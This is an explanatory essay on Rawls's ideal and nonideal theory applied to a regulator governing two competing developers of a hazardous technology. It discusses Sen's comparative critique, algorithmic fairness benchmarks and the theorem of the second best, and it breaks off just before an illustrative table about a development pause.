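# Ideal and Nonideal Targets for Governing Technology When Developers Compete

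## Ideal and nonideal theory, and why competition matters to them

Ideal theory and nonideal theory are two approaches in political philosophy to what laws and institutions should require. In ideal theory, philosophers describe a fully satisfactory arrangement, often assuming that everyone complies with its rules and that conditions are favourable. In nonideal theory, they work out what to do when some people do not comply, when conditions are bad, or when the best arrangement is out of reach. The American philosopher John Rawls introduced the distinction in a 1971 book about justice, which has been the main subject of the debate ever since.

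A public body that governs a dangerous technology faces a similar choice. It can set the standard it would want if every company obeyed, or a target that companies are likely to meet under current conditions. Competition widens the gap between the two. A company that pays to follow a safety rule while its rivals ignore it may lose the market to them, so its willingness to comply depends partly on theirs.

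### Two developers and a regulator

Suppose two companies build the same hazardous technology. Each new version is more useful than the last, and each carries some chance of an accident that would injure thousands of people, most of them customers of neither company. The careful company tests every version for six months and scraps those that fail, while the careless one tests for a week and sells what it has. Customers cannot see the difference and mostly buy whatever is newest. A regulator has legal authority over both companies but only a few inspectors, and it must decide what to require.

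A regulator could rule that no developer may release a version until independent testers estimate the yearly chance of a serious accident at below one in a million. This is an end-state standard, a requirement that would hold in a fully satisfactory arrangement, with no allowance for rivals who break it. Or the regulator could rule that, from next January, each developer must hand over its test results thirty days before a release. This is an interim target, a requirement that developers must meet now, or by a set date or trigger, under existing conditions. Thirty days' notice would not make the technology safe enough, but even a careless developer could comply by January, and a few inspectors could tell whether it had.

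The regulator may also adopt both, with the limit on accidents as its stated goal and the notice rule as a step toward it. The regulator then has to know what purpose the limit serves in the years before anyone meets it.

### The collective-action problem

The careful developer's good example will probably not change the careless one's behavior, because of the incentives they face more than their character. Suppose even the careless company's owners would rather both companies test for six months than neither do so, since accidents would be rarer and neither company would lose customers by being slower than the other. Each company still controls only its own conduct. If its rival rushes, testing for six months loses customers to the rival without making the rival's product any safer. If its rival tests, releasing quickly wins customers. Each company therefore has a reason to rush whatever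 the other does, and when both rush, they get the outcome neither wanted. Economists call this a collective-action problem, in which individually sensible choices produce a result that every party likes less than one they could have reached together.

Rawls (1999) discusses such situations in the revised edition of his 1971 book *A Theory of Justice*, in connection with public goods, which everyone enjoys in the same amount. National defence protects citizens whether or not they pay their taxes, so each is tempted to let others pay. Safety from large accidents is similar, because using a careful developer's products doesn't protect anyone from a careless developer's accident.

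Following the economist Amartya Sen, Rawls separates two problems. In the isolation problem, people who decide separately reach a result that is worse for all of them than some other course, although each decides rationally given what the rest do. The remedy is to find the joint undertaking that would be best for everyone and make it binding. The assurance problem arises after people have agreed. Each is willing to contribute only if the others do, so each needs evidence that the others are keeping their word. Rawls's example is a voluntary income tax. Even citizens who share a sense of justice would come to suspect that some of their neighbours were not paying, would be tempted to stop paying themselves, and might eventually bring the scheme down. A government that enforces the tax removes the grounds for suspicion. Rawls calls this Hobbes's thesis, after the seventeenth-century English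 philosopher, and thinks that among well-disposed people the penalties can be mild and may never be imposed.

The difference affects how much enforcement the regulator needs. If the careless developer rushes mainly because it expects the careful one to start rushing too, a few inspections whose results both companies trust may be enough to stop it. If it rushes because it wants the whole market, or because it does not believe in the danger, inspections will only document the rushing, and the regulator will need penalties larger than the gain from rushing. Theorists quantify this temptation in formal models of technology races. Even without figures, the regulator cannot assume that everyone will follow a rule just because everyone would be better off under it.

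### What Rawls meant

Rawls sought principles to govern the basic structure of society, by which he meant its constitution and main economic and social arrangements. He worked them out for what he called a well-ordered society, in which everyone accepts the same principles of justice and knows that the others accept them, and the main institutions generally satisfy those principles and are generally known to do so. Existing societies are seldom well-ordered, because their members dispute what is just. Rawls nevertheless assumed strict compliance, which most later writers call full compliance, under which everyone acts justly and does their part in upholding just institutions. He also assumed favourable conditions, in which a society is able to live by the principles. Examples of unfavourable conditions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* include citizens whom hunger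 has left unable to reason morally and nations struggling with famine.

Simmons (2010) opens *Ideal and Nonideal Theory* by complaining that for decades few scholars examined the distinction between the two with any care. Simmons also defends the assumption of full compliance, which can look like wishful thinking, and Hendrix (2010) sets out the defence in *Where Should We Expect Social Change in Non-Ideal Theory?* If several societies have different principles of justice and their members follow them, any difference in how the societies turn out is due to the principles. If each society also has a "normal" amount of disobedience, the results become hard to predict and reflect other things besides the principles, so the comparison no longer isolates the principles' effects.

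The regulator can reason in the same way about two candidate safety standards. One might lead to fewer accidents only because inspectors find it easier to police. Knowing this helps the regulator decide what to require next January, but it doesn't show which standard would protect people better if both developers complied.

Full compliance in Rawls's sense is compatible with policing. Because of the assurance problem, Rawls holds that ideal theory itself needs an account of penalties, which help people who are willing to comply stay willing. Full compliance also allows for human limits. Rawls holds fixed the permanent facts of human life, and Hendrix points out that he rules out principles that limited human beings could not comply with. The end state for the two developers would therefore include inspectors as well as a limit on accidents.

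Nonideal theory applies when these assumptions fail, and Rawls divides it according to which of them has failed. One part concerns how to adjust to natural limits and historical accidents that nobody now alive chose, and the other concerns how to respond to injustice. Hendrix observes that real obstacles usually mix the two. The careless developer might be a small firm with no laboratory and nobody trained to run a six-month test, or it might have a good laboratory that it does not use. A fine would do little to the small firm except push it towards bankruptcy or concealment, while access to a shared laboratory would help it considerably. The same access would give the firm with the idle laboratory a benefit it does not need.

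Rawls gives an example of a nonideal rule for a society where rival religious sects are collecting weapons for civil war. The government forbids the possession of firearms and treats a weapon found in someone's house as enough to convict him, unless he can show that another person put it there. Not knowing about the weapon is no defense. Such a statute would be hard to defend in a well-ordered society, since it can punish people who have done no wrong. Rawls thinks citizens might still accept it, provided the punishments are not too severe, because the armed sects threaten their liberty more than the statute does. A careful developer may be in the position of the innocent householder, and may have to put up with searches and paperwork that nobody would impose if all developers were like it.

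Rawls (1999) stated the task of nonideal theory more exactly in *The Law of Peoples*, a later book on relations between states. The task is to find out how people might reach a long-term goal, "usually in gradual steps", through policies that are "morally permissible and politically possible as well as likely to be effective". A policy can pass two of these tests and fail the third. If the regulator's agents burned down the careless developer's factory, they would end the danger from it but commit a crime. A ban on the whole technology might be permissible and effective, but the legislature might be unwilling to pass it. Both developers would sign a voluntary code of conduct, but the careless one would go on as before. The notice rule plausibly passes all three tests, although its effectiveness depends on what the regulator does with the test results. Simmons, as Hendrix reports him, adds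 a test from *A Theory of Justice*, that reformers should remove graver injustices before lesser ones.

Rawls also says that nonideal theory presupposes ideal theory, because until reformers have identified the ideal, "at least in outline", they have nothing to aim at. On Simmons's strict reading, reformers should judge each policy as part of a strategy for removing all injustice, and they may have to accept a policy that does less good now if the alternative would make that goal unreachable. A regulator who followed Simmons would ask both how many accidents the notice rule prevents next year and whether it brings the one-in-a-million limit closer.

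Rawls was less confident than this about how widely the ideal applies. He conceded in *A Theory of Justice* that the people who choose his principles do so with favourable conditions in mind, so the principles may no longer hold in worse ones.

### Three contrasts behind one pair of terms

Many people who argued about ideal theory after Rawls were arguing about different things. Valentini (2012), in *Ideal vs. Non-ideal Theory*, sorted their disputes into three kinds. Another rule that the regulator might adopt, the inspection rule, illustrates how the three differ. It sets up a permanent corps of inspectors who may enter any plant, and any developer that releases a version without their approval must pay a fine larger than its profit from the release.

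Valentini's first contrast is between theory for full compliance and theory for partial compliance, where some agents do not meet a requirement that applies to them. Under partial compliance, the pressing question is what each person ought to do when others do not do their part, and Valentini doubts that one principle answers it in every case. A rich woman who can lift many more people out of poverty at little cost to herself should perhaps give more than her fair share. A man whose lone protest would free no prisoner and only bring him trouble perhaps need not protest. By this contrast, a rule's classification depends on the assumptions behind it as well as on its text. The inspection rule is nonideal because the regulator drafted it expecting the careless developer to cheat. If the regulator had drafted the same words only so that two careful developers could trust each other, Rawls would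 have placed the rule in ideal theory.

The second contrast, between utopian and realistic theory, concerns how far facts about what is feasible should shape principles. Valentini places G. A. Cohen at the utopian end because he held that principles of justice do not depend on facts. Rawls is more realistic, since his principles respond to moderate scarcity and limited altruism. Political realists go further and want philosophers to start from existing power and from human greed and corruptibility. Valentini sees a danger in both directions. Suppose that perfect justice required the wealthy to give away 60 per cent of their income. People would ignore this demand. A philosopher who took their selfishness into account might ask for 1 per cent and would get it, but that figure would hide how badly the wealthy were behaving. A regulator that sets its safety standard at whatever the careless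 developer will tolerate makes this second mistake. The inspection rule is well towards the realistic end, since the regulator has taken the profit motive as a fact and set the fine accordingly.

The third contrast is between end-state and transitional theory. The end-state theorist describes the long-term goal, and the transitional theorist looks for improvements. Sen objected to Rawls that people can often recognise improvements without a picture of perfection. Rawls himself gives an example of a transitional improvement in *A Theory of Justice*. If city-states that used to kill their prisoners of war agree to enslave them instead, he says, the new practice may be less unjust than the old one, although slavery has no place in a just society. The regulator means to keep the inspectors for good, so the inspection rule belongs to ideal theory by this contrast, although it is nonideal by the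 other two.

Conversely, a modest and temporary rule can assume full compliance. For example, the regulator might ask both developers to delay every release by one month for the next two years and send nobody to check. The table applies the three contrasts to all four rules.

| Rule | Compliance assumed | Utopian or realistic | End-state or transitional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident risk below one in a million a year | Full | Towards the utopian: ignores what present tests can establish | End-state |
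| Permanent inspectors, and fines above the profit | Partial | Realistic: built around the profit motive | End-state |
| One month's delay for two years, on trust | Full | Realistic: cheap for both developers | Transitional |
| Test results thirty days before release | Partial | Realistic: within the reach of both developers | Transitional |

Valentini concludes that the right level of idealisation depends on the question. A theory of what a soldier ought to do in battle must allow for fear and confusion, but a standard for measuring how far a society falls short of justice must not allow for people's unjust conduct, or the society will look more just than it is. Likewise, the regulator can use the one-in-a-million limit to measure how dangerous the industry is, but would be unwise to use it as next year's inspection checklist.

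Philosophers have continued to disagree over the terms since Valentini's map. Zofia Stemplowska, Ingrid Robeyns and Adam Swift had already proposed ways of ordering the field in 2008, later writers have proposed others, and some philosophers now doubt that the two expressions pick out any clear concepts. *Ideal and Non-Ideal Theory* (Barrett 2026), a self-described opinionated survey, defines ideal theory by a single feature, its aim of characterising ideal or perfect justice. Full compliance and favourable conditions are not part of this definition, so a philosopher who assumes them has to argue for them, and the arguments may succeed for one purpose and fail for another. Someone measuring how far a society falls short can reasonably suppose that nobody breaks the rules in a perfect society. The same supposition is doubtful in a goal for reform, since a society that abolished its courts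 in expectation of full compliance would have no way to deal with people who still broke the rules.

The definition matters to the regulator because if "ideal" implied by definition that everyone obeys, a critic could dismiss the one-in-a-million limit by pointing to the careless developer. On the narrower definition, the limit describes the best arrangement, and whether it is also sensible to enforce or aim at remains open.

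### From justice to safety

Some of this applies to safety standards with little change. A regulator can ask what it would require if everyone complied and, separately, what to require now. It will avoid a good deal of confusion if it says which question a given rule answers. Rawls's tests for a nonideal policy fit an interim target almost word for word. His distinction between those who cannot comply and those who will not is as useful for companies as for countries, and so is his point that enforcement is part of the end state.

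Other parts do not transfer so well. Rawls confined his principles to the basic structure of a single society, imagined as isolated from all others, and warned that they might not suit private associations or the law of nations. Technology companies are private associations, and the careless developer may be in another country, where the regulator has no authority and no common government can supply the assurance Rawls thought necessary. *The Law of Peoples* is closer to this situation because it considers how well-ordered peoples should deal with "outlaw states", which refuse to follow the shared law. But that discussion is about war and contains little about test results that would help a regulator dealing with a careless company abroad.

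Safety also differs from justice in being open to compromise. For Rawls, the rights secured by justice are not subject to political bargaining, and an injustice is tolerable only when it is needed to avoid a greater one. Accident risk is a matter of degree, and regulators bargain over it constantly. The limit in the example is one in a million rather than zero because the technology is useful and a limit of zero would amount to a ban. An end-state standard for safety therefore already includes a compromise between safety and other goods, even before anyone considers the careless developer. In this respect it resembles what Rawls calls a social ideal, in which justice is weighed alongside efficiency and other virtues. The disagreement between Rawls and Cohen about whether first principles may depend on facts matters much less here, because nobody can set a limit on accidents without knowing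 something about them.

The largest difference is in how much noncompliance the arrangement can tolerate. Rawls requires a just scheme to be "more or less regularly complied with", and he discounts failures as exceptions. This is reasonable for taxes, because a country where one person in fifty cheats still collects most of the revenue and remains about as just as it was. It is also reasonable for a hazard that builds up from many small contributions, such as chimney smoke. But when a technology allows a single company to injure thousands of people in one accident, one careless developer among fifty may be enough to cause the disaster that the standard was meant to prevent, however careful the other forty-nine are. A safety standard of this kind therefore depends mostly on the assumption of compliance, which matters only modestly in a theory of justice.

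The rules also affect compliance. Rawls remarks that people's inclination to act unjustly is not a permanent feature of community life and depends in large part on whether their institutions are just. Likewise, what the regulator has required, checked and punished in the past partly shapes the careless developer's habits and the careful developer's patience. If the careful developer sees that its rival is now testing too under an interim target, a stricter target may become possible two years later. A strict standard that only the careful developer obeys could put that company out of business, leaving the regulator to write its next rule for a market with only the careless developer in it.

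## How an end-state standard is used to judge the present

A regulator can use its ideal as a benchmark for ranking existing arrangements by how far they fall short, as a target for reform, and as a gauge to help people judge which responses to wrongdoing are permissible. Rawls wanted his ideal to serve all three purposes. Moen (2022), in *Making Sense of Full Compliance*, reviews the relevant passages and concludes that an ideal can limit what reformers may demand of people but fails as a benchmark and as a target.

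A standard can have one of the three uses without the others. Suppose the legislature tells the regulator that it will never enforce the one-in-a-million limit on accidents. The regulator can still use the limit solely as a benchmark, publishing each developer's estimated accident risk next to it every year so that insurers and customers can draw their own conclusions.

### The argument that the ideal comes first

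Rawls thought that reformers should give priority to the worst injustices, and that they could identify these "by the extent of the deviation from perfect justice". The argument behind this has two premises:

1. Nobody can call an arrangement deficient without knowing what it falls short of.
2. Only a description of the ideal supplies that knowledge.

It follows that people must work out the ideal before they can judge the present.

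The argument looks attractive to regulators. Suppose inspectors estimate the yearly chance of a serious accident at four in a million for the careful developer and four hundred in a million for the careless one. Without the limit, they could say that the careless company is a hundred times more dangerous, but not whether the careful one is safe enough. The careful company's managers might reasonably think that they had nothing left to do.

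A better alternative is enough to show that something is wrong with the present, even without an end-state standard. If patients in one hospital catch infections twice as often as patients in the hospital across town, the first hospital's managers can see that they should change their procedures. They do not need to describe a hospital free of infection or work out the lowest rate that medicine allows.

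### Sen's mountains

Sen (2008) illustrated this objection with mountains in his lecture *The Idea of Justice*. Knowing that Everest is the tallest mountain in the world does not help us decide whether Kilimanjaro is taller than Mount McKinley. We measure those two and compare them. Similarly, someone can prefer a Picasso to a Dali without first identifying the perfect picture.

Sen's political example is the United States of the time, where more than 40 million people had no medical insurance. He compares it with a United States that had fixed this but kept all its other problems. A theory that only sorts societies into just and unjust classes both as unjust, though the second is plainly better. Sen adds that the eighteenth-century campaigners against slavery would have had little help from a theory that required them to take on every other injustice of their world at the same time.

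Sen argues that we cannot compare societies simply by how far each is from the ideal, as a defender of the benchmark might propose, because there is no single distance. Societies depart from an ideal in different fields, such as liberty and the distribution of income, and in different ways within each field, so somebody has to decide how much each failure counts. A description of the perfect society does not include these weights, because that society has no failures to weigh.

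The regulator's limit has the same defect, although it is a single number. One plant might have a yearly accident risk of ten in a million, where an accident would injure 1,000 people. Another might have a risk of two in a million, where an accident would injure 10,000. The second plant is closer to the limit, but it has 0.02 expected injuries a year, compared with 0.01 at the first, so it is twice as dangerous by that measure. The regulator has to choose between the two measures and cannot use the limit to do so.

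Sen also denies that comparisons must eventually lead to an ideal. A series of comparisons is sure to identify a best option only if the ranking is complete and transitive. A complete ranking leaves no pair undecided, and in a transitive one, if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Sen expects real rankings to have gaps. Inspectors may be unable to rank a design that endangers workers against one that endangers neighbours, but still agree that both are better than what the careless developer sells.

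People can make some comparisons without an ideal, and Rawls did not deny this. He treated the injustice of slavery as a fixed point that any acceptable ideal had to fit, so people could recognise it before they had an ideal. People still disagree about whether harder comparisons, where intuition gives no clear answer, require one.

### What the ideal may still contribute

Defenders say we need principles to make those comparisons, and that we can find some of them only by thinking about the ideal. *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010), from the academic blog Crooked Timber, gives two examples: how to weigh one principle of justice against another, and whether to sacrifice one generation so that later ones can live in a more just society. The regulator faces the second problem if it considers a five-year freeze on new versions, which would hurt people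 who could use the technology now and protect people later. We cannot learn how to balance the two by comparing existing factories.

Suppose that thinking about a perfect arrangement leads the regulator to a principle for balancing benefits and injuries. The regulator can then apply that principle directly to the freeze, without using the perfect arrangement to rank the options. Philosophers call this the redundancy objection. If an arrangement is ideal because it gives people the benefits of the technology with the fewest injuries, inspectors can count benefits and injuries in existing plants. The regulator may have found the principle by imagining perfection, but could also have found it by studying past disasters.

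An ideal would be harder to do without if the quantity being measured could be too high as well as too low. For example, six months of testing might be best because a week misses defects and three years keeps a useful product from people who need it. Inspectors comparing a five-month test with an eight-month test would then want to know the best length. But that length was found by weighing defects against delay, and the inspectors could weigh the same things for the two tests without knowing the best length.

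The limit still separates what is safe enough from what is not, which a ranking cannot do. But a regulator can set such a minimum without having any opinion about the best possible arrangement.

Other philosophers defend ideals without claiming that they are useful. Cohen, whom Valentini placed at the utopian end of the debate, wanted political philosophers to ask "not what we should do but what we should think", a line discussed in Crooked Timber's *Cohen on Rescuing Justice from the Facts (ch.6)* (2009). Estlund's *What Good Is It?* (2011) makes a similar argument using the example of Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept an invitation to review a book and then write the review. Many people think he should decline, because if he accepts he will never write it. Likewise, a society might be obliged to build egalitarian institutions and comply with them, yet do better not to build them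 if its members will not comply. The theory that sets out this obligation would still be correct, even though it would not guide that society's choices.

Estlund admits that truth alone does not make a theory valuable, since a telephone book contains many truths that hardly anyone needs. He tentatively proposes that understanding something important is valuable, just as mathematicians value theorems that nobody will ever apply. He later defended unrealistic theories of justice in the book *Utopophobia*. A regulator with a few inspectors has little use for such knowledge, but it can use Estlund's point that a standard may be right even if people will not meet it. This point supports Valentini's warning against lowering a demand until people will accept it.

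### What an ideal can hide

Steinhoff (2015), in *The Uselessness of Rawls's "Ideal Theory"*, objects on logical grounds to using Rawls's ideal as a benchmark. Under Rawls's theory, a society that is closed to outsiders and in which everyone complies is just if and only if it satisfies his principles. Nothing follows from this about societies that are open or where some people cheat, which includes every society anyone might want to judge. A theorist can add a principle to connect the ideal to these societies but must then justify it, and Steinhoff suspects that any good justification would work just as well without the ideal.

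The philosopher Charles Mills made a harsher charge in *"Ideal Theory" as Ideology* (2005). Ideal theorists, he wrote, rely on "idealization to the exclusion, or at least marginalization, of the actual". He thought their theories leave out domination, exploitation and coercion, and appeal to privileged people because their lives come closest to the model. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson gives an example of how such omissions affect a benchmark. If the ideal society ignores race, then every policy that considers race departs from the ideal, including policies meant to repair the effects of past discrimination. Someone who judges policies by this ideal will recommend abolishing them.

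Leaving something out of a model is different from denying that it exists. An engineer who uses the ideal gas law knows that real molecules attract each other. This is a fair defense of theorists who only want to understand justice. It works less well for people who use the ideal as a benchmark, because they have to describe the present in the ideal's terms before they can compare the two, and the comparison omits whatever those terms can't describe.

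### A parity ideal put to the test

Banks, courts and hospitals use programs that predict who will repay a loan, commit another crime or fall ill, and researchers have proposed many numerical measures of whether such programs treat groups fairly. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (Fazelpour and Lipton, 2020) describes this work as ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers start from an ideal, for example that race or sex should make no difference to a decision. They turn it into a parity measure, which is the gap between two groups on some rate, such as the rate of approved loans. Then they adjust the program to shrink the gap while losing as little accuracy as possible.

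Fazelpour and Lipton object by describing a judge who denies parole to every defendant without looking at the details of any case. The judge treats all groups identically, so there is no unfairness by this measure. Each defendant still has a good complaint, because each had a right to a proper hearing whatever happened to the others.

The same thing can happen by degrees. Suppose a hospital uses a program to screen for a cancer that 100 people in each of two groups have. The program finds 90 of the cancers in group A and 70 in group B. The table compares the program with two possible replacements.

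| Program | Cancers found in group A | Cancers found in group B | Gap | Total found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 70 | 20 | 160 |
| Made less sensitive for group A | 70 | 70 | 0 | 140 |
| Improved for group B | 90 | 80 | 10 | 170 |

The program that misses 20 more cancers in group A is perfect when measured by distance from parity, although it finds no more cancers in group B than before. By the same measure, the program that finds ten more cancers in group B and harms nobody is only halfway to the ideal. A doctor who compared the programs directly, as Sen recommends, would choose the one that finds more cancers in group B.

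Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, call this levelling down and find that many current methods produce it. They object to it when the loss to one group does not help the other. If a clinic has a fixed number of appointments, however, taking some from group A may be the only way to give more to group B. To avoid losses that help no one, they propose minimum rates, which require a program to reach an acceptable level for every group. With a minimum of 75 of every 100 cancers found, only the last program in the table passes.

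Parity measures also ignore how a gap arose. Fazelpour and Lipton note that in American universities, the gap between white and Asian students and the gap between white and Black students both violate parity. Asian students are ahead despite a history of discrimination against them, whereas discrimination helped to cause the gap between white and Black students. A rule that only closes gaps would treat the two alike. They also describe a study of admissions to a graduate programme in computer science, in which an algorithm had to equalise admission rates for men and women without using applicants' sex. It favoured applicants in subfields that women already chose more often, such as human-computer interaction, and put women applying in machine learning, where there were fewer of them, at a disadvantage.

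Sen's point about several distances appears here as a piece of algebra. Journalists accused COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely defendants are to reoffend, of bias against Black defendants. As *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) recounts, its developer replied that critics should not be comparing error rates among people who did or did not reoffend. They should ask whether the program's predictions were equally reliable for each group. The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed how the two are connected, in an equation reproduced in *Embracing Contradiction* (2025):

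FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a program flags people it predicts will reoffend. In each of two groups, 80 per cent of the people it flags do reoffend, and it misses 20 per cent of reoffenders. If half of the first group reoffends and a fifth of the second, the program wrongly flags 20 per cent of the non-reoffenders in the first group and 5 per cent in the second.

Jon Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result that holds except when the program predicts perfectly or the groups have the same underlying rate. Bell and colleagues later softened the conflict by showing that many programs come close to parity on several measures at once. Fazelpour and Lipton do not conclude that fairness is impossible. The court or bank controls only its own predictions and cannot by itself undo the history that made the groups' rates differ. But it has to choose which distance from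 parity to reduce, and the ideal of parity does not determine which.

Some researchers use Rawls to make that choice. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) starts from his principles of justice, which give special weight to the worst off, and concludes that equal false positive rates are the right measure in its example of a bank. This is probably the best evidence from the field that ideal theory can help with a benchmark. But the redundancy objection applies here too, since the bank could ask directly which lending rule leaves its worst-off applicants best off.

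### A parity benchmark in a market

In 2022 Meta, the owner of Facebook, settled a case with the US Department of Justice over discrimination in housing advertisements. It agreed that the people who saw an ad should resemble the people eligible to see it. Under the settlement, the difference is measured as a variance, half the sum of the gaps between each group's share of the eligible audience and its share of the times the ad appeared. If men and women each make up half of the eligible audience, and 40 per cent of the showings go to men and 60 per cent to women, the variance is ½ (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1, or 10 per cent. Meta had to keep the variance by sex at or below 10 per cent for 91.7 per cent of housing ads that appeared at least 1,000 times.

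Suppose such an ad appeared 400 times to men and 600 times to women. Meta could reach a variance of zero by moving 100 showings from women to men, or by dropping 200 of the showings to women. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, found that the settlement permits the second method. The settlement also counts showings instead of people, so Meta can lower the variance by showing an ad to the same man repeatedly. An outside reviewer checks compliance by recalculating the variance from totals that Meta provides, and receives no information about costs.

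Imana and colleagues then bought pairs of real ads that were identical except that Meta's correction system applied to only one ad in each pair. The system reduced the variance, but it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so the same budget reached fewer people. When the researchers instead split an advertiser's budget between groups, they reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did. Parity therefore did not require the loss in reach. The benchmark could not detect that loss, and a company under commercial pressure had no reason to look for one that fell on its customers.

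### The argument since 2020

Many researchers have responded by changing what the benchmark measures, and few have given up benchmarks altogether. They often replace equality between groups with the position of the worst-off group, which is closer to Rawls's own concern. In the model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), a decision-maker that gives more weight to equality may start rejecting applicants from the advantaged group whom it used to accept, whereas giving more weight to the worst-off group lowers no group's acceptance rate.

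Pricing simulations in *Learning Fair Demand Models* (2026) support the same conclusion. A rule that equalised the model's errors between groups lowered profit, consumer surplus and total welfare once its strength reached 0.6 on a scale from zero to one. A mild Rawlsian rule, at strength 0.2, raised all three under one of the two methods tested. This result shows that such gains are possible, but not that they are typical.

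Narrowing a gap without making anyone worse off can require a larger budget. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) concerns environmental policies that affect richer and poorer areas. The fairest policy narrowed the gap partly by giving the richer areas less benefit than they could have had. A fair policy needed a budget of at least 30 per cent to keep the richer areas as well off as they were under the policy that maximised total welfare on a 20 per cent budget. Planners who cannot raise the budget will be tempted to narrow the gap by reducing the benefit to richer areas, and a benchmark that measures only the gap will not show this.

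*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) argues that because no bank or court makes perfect decisions, researchers should look at who bears the deviations from the ideal distribution as well as at the ideal itself. Two courts might make the same number of mistakes, but one might spread them evenly while the other makes nearly all of them against one group.

Estrada (2020), in *Ideal theory in AI ethics*, extends Mills's charge beyond fairness measures to the whole field of AI ethics. Estrada argues that ideals appeal to the field because scholars from different disciplines can easily agree that fairness is a virtue and build on that agreement, while deciding what fairness requires in a real case is much harder. Estrada adds that the technology companies that fund much of this work have little reason to object to the abstraction.

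Pattison (2025) makes the boldest claim for Sen's side in *The Non-Ideal Turn in AI Alignment*, an essay on how developers train chatbots. People compare two answers and choose the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more answers like it. Pattison notes that developers improved their models this way without first agreeing on what a perfectly just machine would do. This is good evidence that developers can make progress before they agree on an ideal. It is weaker evidence that comparisons are enough, because a person shown two dangerous answers still has to choose one, and the choice leaves no record that both were unacceptable. Pattison expects ideals to become useful again, as a supplement, when developers have to plan over long periods, decide what a system positively ought to do, or serve cultures that disagree.

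## Why a step towards the ideal can make things worse

A regulator can compare two safety rules without an ideal, but may still not know where a series of such rules should lead. If its target is the one-in-a-million limit, it will sometimes choose the weaker of two rules for next year because only that rule leads towards the limit.

### Why reformers might need a destination

In Sen's example, a climber can compare the heights of two mountains without having heard of Everest. Wiens (2014), in *Against Ideal Guidance*, reports Simmons's answer that a climber who wants to reach the highest summit, and not merely somewhere higher, has to know where Everest is before choosing a path. The nearest uphill path may end on a foothill, and the climber would then have to come down before going higher.

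Barrett explains why reform can resemble this climb. Two reforms may each be an improvement on its own but do harm together. Some people fear, for example, that a country could sustain generous welfare or open borders but not both. Order can matter too. Even if both policies would work well together, a country that opened its borders first might lose the public support it needed for the welfare programme.

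The regulator is most likely to meet this problem in a bargain. Suppose the careless developer offers to obey the thirty-day notice rule if the legislature guarantees that it will face no further safety rules for ten years. The notice would prevent some accidents from the first month, so a regulator that only compared next year with this year would accept. But the guarantee rules out both inspectors and the limit on accidents, so Simmons would probably advise the regulator to refuse, even though more people would be hurt next year.

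This advice depends on predicting which steps will block further progress towards the ideal. Hendrix points out that reformers can't do that without a theory of what stands in their way. He takes one theory from Mill, in which the main obstacle is inherited ideas that people have never examined, and a very different one from Marx, in which it is economic interests. If the careless developer's managers simply don't believe in the danger, the notice rule may prepare the way for stricter ones, because each bad test result is evidence that they are wrong. If they rush because their investors profit from it, the rule doesn't reduce those profits, and the company can spend some of them on lobbying against the next rule. Hendrix suggests that reformers may do best to start with the injustices they already know how to reduce, even if the ideal comes first logically.

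### The theorem of the second best

Simmons's strategy also needs a way to tell whether a step leads towards the ideal. The obvious test, whether the step makes the present look more like the ideal, is unreliable because of a theorem that the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. If an ideal consists of several conditions and one of them cannot be met, the others, they wrote, "although still attainable, are, in general, no longer desirable". The best remaining option, called the second best, may look quite unlike the ideal.

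The political theorist Robert Goodin illustrated this with a car buyer who wants a new silver Rolls-Royce. If the dealer has none, the buyer may prefer a one-year-old black Mercedes to a new silver Ford, even though the Ford has two of the three features of the ideal car and the Mercedes has none.

Lipsey and Lancaster were writing about efficient economies, in which nobody can gain unless someone else loses. *Assessing Ideal Theories* (Wiens 2015) uses an economy with three goods. A pound of apples costs $3 to produce, a pound of bananas $1 and a coconut $1.50. If every good sells at cost, shoppers and producers trade goods off at the same rates, as efficiency requires. Then a monopolist takes over coconut production and charges $3 per coconut. Shoppers now treat a coconut as equal to a pound of apples, although the resources that go into a pound of apples would produce two coconuts. The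 economy therefore produces too few coconuts.

A government that can't break up the coconut monopoly may be wrong to make bananas sell at cost, as they would in the ideal economy. If shoppers switch to bananas when coconuts are expensive, they are already buying too many bananas, and a tax on bananas would send some of them back to coconuts. If shoppers eat the two fruits together, a subsidy on bananas might work better. The right price depends on how people respond, which the description of the ideal economy doesn't include.

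The formal version is short. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the quantities of coconuts, bananas and apples. The function F(x₁, x₂, x₃) measures how well off people are, and the equation G(x₁, x₂, x₃) = 0 describes the combinations that the economy can produce. F₁ is the gain from slightly more coconuts, G₁ is what it costs to produce them, and the other subscripts work in the same way. At the ideal point,

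F₁/F₃ = G₁/G₃ and F₂/F₃ = G₂/G₃

The monopoly breaks the coconut condition and replaces it with

F₁/F₃ = k × G₁/G₃

Here k is 2, because the monopolist charges twice the cost. Lipsey and Lancaster maximised F again with this as an extra constraint, and the banana condition became

F₂/F₃ = G₂/G₃ × (1 + μH₂/βG₂) / (1 + μH₃/βG₃)

β and μ reflect how much the production limits and the monopoly each hold F down. H₂ and H₃ measure how a slight increase in bananas or apples would affect the broken coconut condition. The government could keep pricing bananas at cost if the fraction at the end were always 1, but it is 1 only in special cases, roughly those in which the value of one good doesn't depend on the amounts of the others. Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, cites economists who regard such cases as unusual in an economy with thousands of products.

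Economists still argue about how cautious this should make a government. Yew-Kwang Ng held that a government that can reach neither the ideal nor the second best should, in quite general circumstances, meet whichever ideal conditions it can. Lipsey (2012), in *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory*, disputed this, arguing that the theorem of the second best shows that the effect of any one policy change depends on its context.

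### A pause that raises the risk

When two developers compete, the effect of what one does depends on what the other does. Suppose that the two companies have moved on to a far more dangerous generation of their technology, and that the regulator would ideally have both pause until they know how to make it safe. The regulator's staff estimate the chance of a disaster over the next ten years under four arrangements. The figures are invented.

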